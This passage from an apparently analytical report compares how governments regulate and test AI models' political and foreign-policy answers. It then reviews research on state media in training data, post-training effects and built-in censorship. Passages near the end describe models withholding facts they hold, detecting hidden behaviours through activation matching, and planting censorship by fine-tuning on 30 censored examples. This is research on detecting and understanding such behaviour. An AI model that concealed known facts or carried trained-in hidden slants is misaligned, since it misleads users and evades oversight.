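Vietnam's rules cover far more companies than Russia's but have fewer requirements about a model's opinions. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Law 134/2025/QH15, has been in force since 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam, except for activities that serve only defence, security or encryption.

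Under the principles in Article 4, AI activities must ensure human rights, privacy, national interests, public interests and national security, and must comply with ethical standards and "Vietnamese cultural values". The article also calls for fairness and non-discrimination. Officials can use these principles to interpret the rest of the law, but they are too general to show developers which answers to change. The article doesn't define cultural values or specify what a model should do when the national interest conflicts with the accuracy of an answer.

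Article 7 is more definite. It prohibits developing, providing or using an AI system for the purpose of creating or spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security, social order or safety. If a chatbot told a Vietnamese user that the Paracel Islands, which both China and Vietnam claim, belong to China, an official might call the statement false and a danger to national security. But it would be difficult to show that the company had built or offered the chatbot for that purpose, and harder still to show that one answer could cause serious danger. The article fits a deliberate campaign of forged videos much better than it fits a chatbot's mistaken answer.

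Article 9 classifies a system as high-risk if it could cause significant damage to life, health, people's rights, national interests, public interests or national security. The provider classifies the system itself before launch and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. Inspectors who find a discrepancy or a dishonest declaration can request a new classification or suspend use of the system. In theory, the ministry could use this article to insist that a chatbot threatens the national interest if its answers about the islands contradict the government's position.

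Even then, the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass does not include a set of political questions or a required share of acceptable answers. It checks the duties in Article 14, which concern risk management, data quality, technical records, human supervision, transparency and incident handling. For most high-risk systems the provider may do the assessment itself, but those on a list drawn up by the prime minister need a certificate from a registered body. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact in Vietnam, and if the system requires a certificate, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

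The authorities can nevertheless put considerable pressure on a company. Inspectors may demand training data and logs, and after a serious incident they may request the suspension or recall of a system. The definition of a serious incident includes significant damage to public order. Offenders face administrative sanctions or criminal liability and must compensate for any damage they cause, but the article on violations sets no amounts.

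None of the provisions on principles, prohibitions, risk or ethics in Vietnam's AI law mentions territory, borders or islands. Article 26 bases the ethics framework on safety, human and citizen rights, happiness and sustainable development, and innovation. It encourages but does not require companies to apply the framework, although Article 27 makes state bodies responsible for complying with it when they use AI. The law's references to sovereignty mainly concern Vietnam's control over its own AI technology, through domestic infrastructure, data and language models.

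The new AI law leaves the detailed criteria for classifying risk to government decrees, which could add a more specific duty. Vietnam has written such a duty before. A 2020 decree on penalties in telecommunications and online services set a fine of 10 to 20 million dong (roughly $400 to $800) for sharing on social networks a map of Vietnam that omits or misrepresents national sovereignty. In 2023 the authorities banned the film *Barbie* because of a scene with a map that, in their view, showed China's claim in the South China Sea. Officials who wanted to act against an AI-generated map would probably find the older rules on maps more useful than the AI law.

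### India: an advisory that borrowed its foreign policy

India has written more explicit rules, though for internet platforms rather than AI. Its Information Technology Rules of 2021 require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting several kinds of content. One clause covers anything that threatens the unity, integrity, defence, security or sovereignty of India, or its "friendly relations with foreign States", as well as insults to other nations. Other clauses cover obscenity, invasions of privacy, harm to children and malicious software.

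The government extended this list to AI models after a dispute about the prime minister. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist and posted the reply, which said that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, publicly accused Google of violating the rules. On 1 March his ministry issued an advisory calling on platforms to ensure that AI models on their services did not let users share unlawful content as described in the 2021 rules, and did not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections.

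The most controversial paragraph of the advisory required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable models to users in India, and to label the models' answers as possibly unreliable. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done. Start-ups and investors objected that almost any new model could count as unreliable, and Chandrasekhar replied that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms.

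On 15 March 2024, two weeks later, the ministry replaced the document with an advisory that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. The new advisory kept the label for unreliable models, the clause on bias and elections, and the reference to unlawful content. Neither version mentions borders, Kashmir or foreign policy. Both include the duty not to endanger India's relations with other states only by citing the rule that contains it.

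It is uncertain how far that duty binds a chatbot. An advisory is weaker than a rule, and the ministry attached no test or filing requirement to it. A platform that neglects its duties under the 2021 rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so the company behind it may have no such immunity to lose. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act is a stronger tool. It allows the government to block online content in the interests of sovereignty, security or friendly relations with foreign states, and a platform's managers who disobey a blocking order risk up to seven years in prison. But the section applies to particular content after it has appeared and sets no standard for a model before launch.

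India's law on maps is the clearest example of an explicit duty. Under the Criminal Law (Amendment) Act of 1961, a person who questions India's frontiers in a way likely to harm the country's safety or security can go to prison for up to three years. A later amendment made it an offence to publish a map of India that differs from the official Survey of India maps, punishable by up to six months in prison, though only the government can bring the complaint. The official maps include the parts of Kashmir that Pakistan and China control.

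The law's wording is broad enough to cover a map drawn by an AI model, and perhaps a written answer. It does not specify who the publisher is when a user requests a map, a model draws it and the user posts it. The best-known disputes have involved ordinary graphics. At the end of 2022, for instance, Chandrasekhar told WhatsApp to correct a map of India in a New Year video, and the company removed it and apologised. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted over a chatbot's answer or an AI-generated map, so how far the law applies to models is still open to interpretation.

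### Turkey and orders against particular chatbots

A government without rules for AI models can still act against a model under its ordinary laws. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, in replies on the social network X. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered a block on access to some of the chatbot's output. Insulting the president was already a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and a separate law protects Atatürk's memory.

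The court judged a model's output partly by its effect on the head of state and a national symbol, so its order fits the definition of a national-interest requirement. The order did not concern foreign policy or specify how xAI should train the next version of Grok. A court can block a chatbot's replies much more easily when they appear on a social network, where each has its own address. If the same insult appeared in a private conversation, the court could block little except the whole service.

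A state may block a chatbot for reasons other than political control. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because users were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. A simple count of countries with orders against chatbots would group these cases with Turkey's, although the harm to the people in the images does not depend on anyone's view of the state.

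### The requirements compared

Of the four states, India has the most explicit wording on borders and foreign relations, but it comes from laws that predate today's chatbots or cover platforms in general. Russia comes closest to having a dedicated test of political values, though only for a limited group of models. Vietnam's AI law covers the most companies but is the least clear about what counts as a politically acceptable answer.

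| State and main text | Who must comply | How officials check | Consequence | Explicit foreign-policy duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Law 243-FZ (2026) | Developers seeking sovereign or national status | Examination by a state institute, in draft | No status or privileges; specific fines not yet set | No, but models must obey Russian law, including on territory |
| Vietnam: Law 134/2025/QH15 | Domestic and foreign organisations and individuals in AI activities in Vietnam | Self-classification, conformity assessment for high risk, inspections | Suspension, administrative or criminal liability, compensation | No; general clauses on national interests and security |
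| India: advisory of 15 March 2024, with the 2021 platform rules | Platforms that offer AI models | No advance test; action after publication | Possible loss of immunity; blocking orders under a separate law | Yes, in the platform rules: "friendly relations with foreign States" |
| India: map law of 1961, as amended | Anyone who publishes a map of India | Prosecution on the government's complaint | Up to six months in prison, a fine or both | Yes, on borders; no known use against AI output |
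| Turkey: court order of July 2025 | Grok, for particular replies | Prosecutors and a court, after publication | Blocked content | No; protects the president and Atatürk |

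## What do the United States and its allies ask of models on foreign policy?

The US federal government influences AI models mainly as a large customer and as a tester of other countries' products. Both roles took their present form on 23 July 2025, when the White House published an AI Action Plan and President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. No federal law requires a company to have officials check what its chatbot tells the public about Taiwan or Ukraine.

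Most of the plan concerns matters such as research funding, robotics and computing power, but three recommendations in AGORA's text of it, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), deal with what models tell people. They appear under a heading about free speech and "American values". The first is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks. The second is for agencies to buy only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The third is for CAISI, which is part of NIST, to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish the results where appropriate.

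Only the third concerns a foreign state, and it is in tension with the first. The government was removing references to misinformation from the guide it offers American developers while starting to measure misinformation in Chinese models. A defender of the plan could reply that exposing a foreign government's propaganda is different from encouraging companies to police what Americans say. That is a fair distinction, but both require someone to decide which statements are misleading.

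The plan also calls for leading American open-weight models "founded on American values", on the grounds that such models could become global standards and so have strategic value. It does not require any model to express these values, and it does not define them, whereas Russia's decree includes a list of values.

### What the purchasing rules cover

The purchasing documents that followed deal mostly with domestic politics. They address foreign governments through questions about where a developer trained its model and whose rules it changed the model to meet.

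| Document | Status | On domestic politics | On foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Applies to federal purchases | Opposes "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Nothing |
| Budget office memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Expires after two years unless extended | Turns the order into contract terms | Agencies may ask about training abroad and changes made for other governments |
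| Purchasing agency's draft clause, March 2026 | Replaced in June | Contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply | Bans foreign AI systems; requires disclosure of changes |
| Revised draft clause, June 2026 | Proposal, open for comment until 3 August 2026 | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | Favours models under US control; keeps the disclosure |

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where good information is lacking or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. All the order's examples come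 from American arguments about race and sex; one is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said that DEI was the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

The first condition could still rule out foreign propaganda. A model that denied the killings in Beijing in 1989 would fail a test of historical accuracy, whoever built it. But neither condition requires a model to adopt US foreign policy. In January 2025 Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" for federal purposes, and the order he signed six months later does not specify which name a purchased model should use. As worded, the order would allow a model to contradict the State Department if the evidence supported the model's answer.

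The second condition is fairly easy to satisfy, because the order requires the budget office to let vendors meet their duty of transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that doesn't comply gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it still doesn't comply and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the model. The order also advises restraint in regulating models sold to private customers, so an American company can keep selling them a model that fails both conditions.

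### What agencies may ask about foreign rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put the order into practice on 11 December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every request to buy a language model must now ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

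An agency that wants more assurance may ask further questions, including whether any training or development took place outside the United States, and if so what kind and where. It may also ask whether the developer modified the model to comply with regulation from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The memo also suggests that some vendors should supply test results in several languages, which could expose a gap like the one Li found in DeepSeek.

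The second question is broadly worded. It covers companies that altered their models to complete a filing in Beijing, to comply with the European Union's AI Act or, read literally, to satisfy California. The memo does not treat any answer as disqualifying. An agency that learns that a vendor redraws India's borders for Indian users has to decide for itself whether that matters for, say, a tool that summarises tax correspondence.

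The memo does not bind national security systems, where foreign influence would presumably matter most, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there as far as practicable. It also exempts models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence, which is how an official would normally get a DeepSeek or Alibaba model. It only advises agencies to check these models against the principles before use. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism of self-evaluation also applies to China's question banks.

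### From a ban on foreign models to a preference

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, proposed much stricter requirements in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Contractors would also have had to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the system to comply with rules from outside the federal government.

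That prohibition is better understood as a rule about supply chains, because it applied regardless of what a model says. It would have excluded a French model even if its answers were identical to an American model's. An American model that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan would have passed this part of the clause.

Contractors objected, partly because so much AI software contains foreign open-source code, and GSA rewrote the clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The version of 17 June requires contractors to "maximize the use of" models that meet tests of US jurisdiction and control. It allows incidental foreign components, such as open-source code or published research, if they create no risk of foreign control. It keeps the duty to disclose changes made for other governments.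 GSA explained in its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was gathering comments before deciding on any further action.

By contrast, the neutrality condition became stricter. In March contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, but the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. It also dropped DEI as the named example, so the ban on "ideological dogma" could more naturally cover a foreign political party's doctrine as well as an American campus one. Pullin and colleagues point out that the draft also lists ways such content might get into a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and standing instructions.

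Both drafts would let the government test a contractor's system at any time with its own questions. Under the June version, it would have to reveal those questions only if it used the results to take action against the contractor. This secrecy would make it harder to train a model to the test than under Russia's draft. But a contractor would have to guess what the government regards as ideological, much as the company in Hangzhou had to guess why it had failed its examination. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the government would have to give the contractor written notice and a chance to correct the fault before ending a contract on these grounds.

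### America.gov

The federal government also offers the public a chatbot on America.gov. In September 2026, the chatbot stopped answering some political questions after contradicting the president. The timing suggests that someone restricted it because of what it had said, but does not prove this.

The episode exposes a weakness in the purchasing rules. If an agency bought the underlying model, the truth-seeking condition applies to it, and a truthful answer complies even if it embarrasses the president. But neither principle forbids silence, and the American rules have no equivalent of China's limit on refusing legitimate questions. GSA's March draft would have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. That ban would not have stopped the government from restricting its own chatbot, and the June draft removed it.

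### How CAISI scores a model's politics

American policy deals directly with foreign-policy sensitivities in its evaluations of Chinese models, which began before the Action Plan. In July 2025 Reuters saw a memo showing that American officials had been testing models including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. According to *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, as carried by The Standard, the officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and, when it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's line. The Chinese embassy did not address the memo, but said that China was building an AI governance system with its own national characteristics.

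CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks that mostly measured skills such as programming and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the political result alongside findings on cost, computer security and misuse.

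Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the political test's first set has 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which the model answers in its own words. CAISI pairs the questions with "narrative flags", which mark claims that it attributes to the Chinese Communist Party. It asks the questions in more than one language and checks each answer for the flagged claims. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question from the set.

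If a question has four flagged claims and an answer repeats one of them, that answer scores 25%. The model's overall score is the average over all the questions. A model could therefore score 25% by repeating a quarter of the party's claims on every question, or by repeating all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. The average doesn't distinguish between these two models, though the second would be far more worrying to someone who asked about a subject on which it repeats every claim.

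TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in the first round, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and four to six times the American rate in Chinese, a difference that CAISI's fourfold headline figure does not show.

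The American models did not score zero either. They may have learned some of Beijing's claims from their training text, as the non-Chinese models that Yang and colleagues tested probably did. Or the marking may sometimes have flagged answers that only described the party's position. Such errors would matter more for a score of 3% than for one of 12%.

In December 2025 CAISI published a second round, focused on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, nearly four times the 7% it agreed with in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did about as badly in Chinese. Scores within the second round can be compared with each other, but CAISI had added questions and flags since the first round and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly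 comparable. The difference between V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% therefore doesn't show that Chinese models became twice as obedient within three months.

Daily Security Review read the first report as evidence that the alignment is built into the model and isn't specific to one language. The numbers support the first claim but not the second, because the language made a great difference. TechRepublic notes that the pattern appeared in copies running locally, outside DeepSeek's service, so the filter that erased Li's answers in DeepSeek's app cannot have produced it.

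### What the score leaves out

CAISI labels its chart of these results as a measure of censorship, with higher scores meaning more censored, but the score measures agreement. As on the main Chinese test, a model that refused or deflected every question would get a perfect score, here 0%, unless CAISI counts such replies differently. The July 2025 memo described a better method, which scores whether the model engaged separately from what it said.

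The test also provides little information about the products most people use, because CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it did not use the Chinese companies' online services, which might give different results. But CAISI's method is more relevant for an American company that wants to build a product on a downloaded model.

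A third omission is an equivalent set of questions about Washington's claims. American models answer the questions about Beijing's, but neither the NIST release nor the Kimi page mentions such a set. The results can show that DeepSeek's models agree with the Chinese government more than OpenAI's do, but not which company's models agree more with the American government.

CAISI seems to have given the measure less prominence since then. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, covers ability and cost but has no score for narratives or censorship. The July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model by the Beijing company Z.ai, adds tests of computer security and of whether the model refuses dangerous requests in biology and hacking, but it also has no tests on politics. NIST has since renamed the agency, and its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards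 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the agency's tasks. The Action Plan did not require publication in every case.

### Matters of record and matters of opinion

The obvious objection to the test is that the United States was judging a rival's models. It chose the questions, decided which Chinese claims were misleading and announced that Chinese models had done worse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the test look less impartial by declaring in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that CAISI warned that the results were preliminary and that it was not endorsing any system.

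Many of the claims at issue are matters of record, and a false statement remains false when a rival government points it out. Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, regardless of anyone's foreign policy. But official claims often mix factual errors with political positions, and a grader could mistake one for the other, as claims about Taiwan show. "Beijing governs Taiwan today" is false. "Taiwan has always been part of China" is hard to reconcile with Japan's rule over the island from 1895 to 1945. "Taiwan is part of China" is a claim about sovereignty. The United States has for decades acknowledged that Beijing holds this view without endorsing it or taking a position of its own, so a test that marked the claim as inaccurate would go further than American policy does.

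Readers can't tell how many items in CAISI's set are matters of record, because neither NIST's release nor the page on Kimi prints a single question or flagged claim. The release calls the narratives "inaccurate and misleading". An inaccurate claim conflicts with evidence that anyone can look up, but a claim may also be misleading because of what it leaves out, and deciding that requires a view about what a fair account would include. The reply is plausible for a good part of any test on modern Chinese history, but the published summaries do not demonstrate it. The gap between a model's Chinese and English scores is less vulnerable to the objection, because the same flags, fair or unfair, apply in both languages, and the model still agreed with the flagged claims far more often in one.

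Others have treated the results as settled. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. By then, members of Congress had already introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP had complained that the model covertly censors and manipulates information under Chinese law, but it gave at least as much weight to the data the app sends to China and to allegations of stolen technology. In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that widespread use of Chinese systems embeds the party's ideology abroad even without any action by Beijing.

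NIST has also announced an agreement under which CAISI, the tester, helps GSA, the buyer, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. If those evaluations included the political test, scores on it could determine who gets a contract.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

American allies and partners in Asia have more reason to care about the answers Chinese models give about them, because the disputed territory or history is often their own. But their formal bans have been based mostly on data protection and computer security.

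Taiwan comes closest to an official political test. In January 2025 its digital ministry barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, citing information security. That November its National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published an inspection of five Chinese models, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Most of the inspection concerned how the apps collect data, but the bureau also objected to answers that described Taiwan as under Beijing's rule or avoided words such as "democracy". It advised the public against downloading the apps but did not set a standard for models to meet.

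The Taiwanese government also has a national model, TAIDE, which it began developing in 2023, partly to give the island an alternative to Chinese chatbots. That autumn, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institute, withdrew an experimental model after it gave answers suited to the mainland, such as 1 October for the national day. A rule against Chinese developers would not have prevented this, because Taiwanese researchers had built the model on Meta's Llama, using training material from China.

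South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company changed how it handled personal data. The national intelligence service raised a separate complaint about DeepSeek's answers, which was not the reason for the suspension. When its officials asked in Korean where kimchi comes from, DeepSeek called it a Korean dish, but when they asked in Chinese, it said kimchi comes from China. South Korea and China dispute the dish's origin, and asking the same question in both languages was a sensible test, though a very small one.

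Japan's government warned its ministries about data being stored on Chinese servers. Itsunori Onodera, a legislator who was then policy chief of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, raised a political complaint. He told parliament in early 2025 that DeepSeek had described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, as Chinese territory. Officials did not turn his complaint into a test for AI models.

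### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require models to agree with the EU's foreign policy, and it contains no measure of whether they repeat a foreign government's. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, not over its answers on foreign policy.

Some European officials think this leaves a gap. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, reports tests of models built on Chinese foundations and argues that, under the Act's current provisions, people in the EU could plausibly encounter the Chinese government's narratives. The report distinguishes simple censorship from "guidance of public opinion", the Chinese Communist Party's term for shaping what people think by choosing what they read. Similarly, according to CEPA, an American think tank on European affairs, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek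 answered a question about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha with vague references to international concern, then added, without being asked, that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

That sentence would be difficult to regulate because it is a government's description of its own conduct. A European might find it absurd, but no fact-checker could easily mark it as false. A rule against it would have to either list unwelcome official claims or require models to leave diplomatic statements out of answers unless the user asked for them. The second option would be easier to defend because an examiner could apply it to a European government's slogans as well as to China's.

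## How does a government's position reach a model's answers?

DeepSeek's unprompted remark that China had always supported peace and dialogue could have come from several places. The model may have learned it from Chinese news reports. The company may have rewarded similar answers during post-training or asked for them in hidden instructions. If web search was on, the chatbot may have found the claim on a ministry's website. Each route would leave different evidence, and any of them could occur without a law that binds the developer.

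### State media in the training text

A government that controls its newspapers also controls much of the text available in its language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) examines in six studies how this control affects models' answers.

They first looked for the Chinese government's wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets "state-coordinated media". A CulturaX document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number that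 came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matches.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave five models the first ten words of 1,000 such phrases, each twenty words long. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. If a model can complete a phrase, the phrase was probably in its training data, but it may not affect the model's other answers.

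The third study tested the effect directly by training copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China is a democracy, not an autocracy, while the original and the copy trained on random web text both called it an autocracy.

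This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and observed the result, so it is the best evidence of a cause. But it is a poor guide to how large the effect is in commercial models. Recently added documents influence a model more, as the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and in a commercial model's training data the same articles would have been scattered among trillions of other words.

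If commercial models learned from this material, they should favour China's government more when users write in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. When AI models judged the answers, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same gap with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

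The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power, compared with answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about the same as those in English or slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

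The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since retired most of the models, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, a page of the project's website, every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its English answers were already strongly favourable. Unlike the original audits, the new ones left out questions that a model refused in either language, which matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they refused more than a fifth of the questions. Another page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases, although the researchers told only the new models to continue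 the text without comment. The pattern across countries also held when the researchers tested GPT-5.5.

This could happen without any government requiring anything of OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers have no evidence that states were trying to influence the models, though they expect some to try now.

### Text that never arrives

Censorship also removes text, which is harder to detect because a missing article leaves no phrase to search for. The sign would be a model that cannot state a fact however the user asks, because it never encountered that fact in any language. China's 5% limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content in a source makes some of this removal mandatory. Elsewhere, text is missing for commercial reasons, because many independent newspapers charge for access or sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data, while state media are usually free to collect.

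Chinese models are evasive about well-known events for reasons other than missing training text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests and similar subjects but occasionally answered correctly. The models therefore had the information, and something later in the process kept it out of most answers.

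### What post-training adds

One way to find out is to compare a base model with the finished version. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven open-weight models, each from a different company, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote short descriptions of 79 disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names of real countries. They asked the models in English, French and Chinese which side had acted more justifiably and which less, and kept the 31 disputes on which the two questions gave consistent results.

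The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model picks China, so 0 means no preference and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. The models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, although only Qwen ended up with a clear preference for China. With only seven models, a six-to-one split could easily be chance.

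No law obliged Meta, Google or Mistral to make their models less favourable to China. The change may have come from the people who rate answers preferring those that sound reasonable to them, or it may be a side effect of training for something else. Bladon and Bent cannot distinguish these explanations from a deliberate choice.

Bladon and Bent measured something different from Waight and colleagues, whose findings their title seems to contradict. They asked models to take sides in invented disputes, and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Multiple-choice questions may also fail to bring out a base model's preference. All seven base models moved towards China when the disputes were in Chinese, most of them only slightly, which hints that training text has an effect. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, likewise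 found that the political stances in open training data correlate strongly with models' answers, and that most base models already show this correlation. The most likely explanation is that training text gives a model a political leaning, which post-training can then strengthen, hide or reverse.

An experiment on models' internal activity provides evidence on the subjects that Bladon and Bent left out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5's base model to reproduce the finished version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two models' activity then matched on other subjects too, but remained far apart on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure produced no such gap in a pair of Llama 2 models. Alibaba's post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model handles these subjects in particular, though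 the experiment cannot show that anyone intended it.

A test question can turn a vague legal duty into a definite right answer. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) examined how well models recognise risky content. Its questions included one on sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which both China and the Philippines claim, and one on the promotion of extremism. The paper recorded DeepSeek-V3's answer on the reef as a misjudgment and an older Qwen model's as correct. A company that trained a model to pass such a test would teach it a territorial claim as part of its safety training.

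### Restrictions in the downloaded model

Testing DeepSeek's app cannot show whether the model or its filter is responsible for an answer. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *R1dacted* by testing downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1 outside the company's service. They collected questions about subjects in an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. They then kept only the 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly.

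R1 gave a template answer in 97.3% of these cases and refused in the rest. Either way, it skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes before an answer. An empty reasoning section is therefore a useful sign of a restriction inside the model. Translating the questions into Chinese reduced the censorship rate slightly, to 99.6%. Translating them into Korean or Farsi reduced it much more, to 81% and 61% respectively.

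The researchers had selected these questions because they were censored in English, so the rates do not show how often R1 censors political questions in general. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released only weeks earlier, censored 13% of the 10,030 questions. The selection exaggerates the difference, since the researchers had chosen questions that R1 censors. Still, both models came from the same company under the same law, so the law alone cannot explain why R1 was so much stricter. A small difference in the training examples might explain it. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, it censored 191 of 200 new questions about the island.

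### Hidden instructions and output filters

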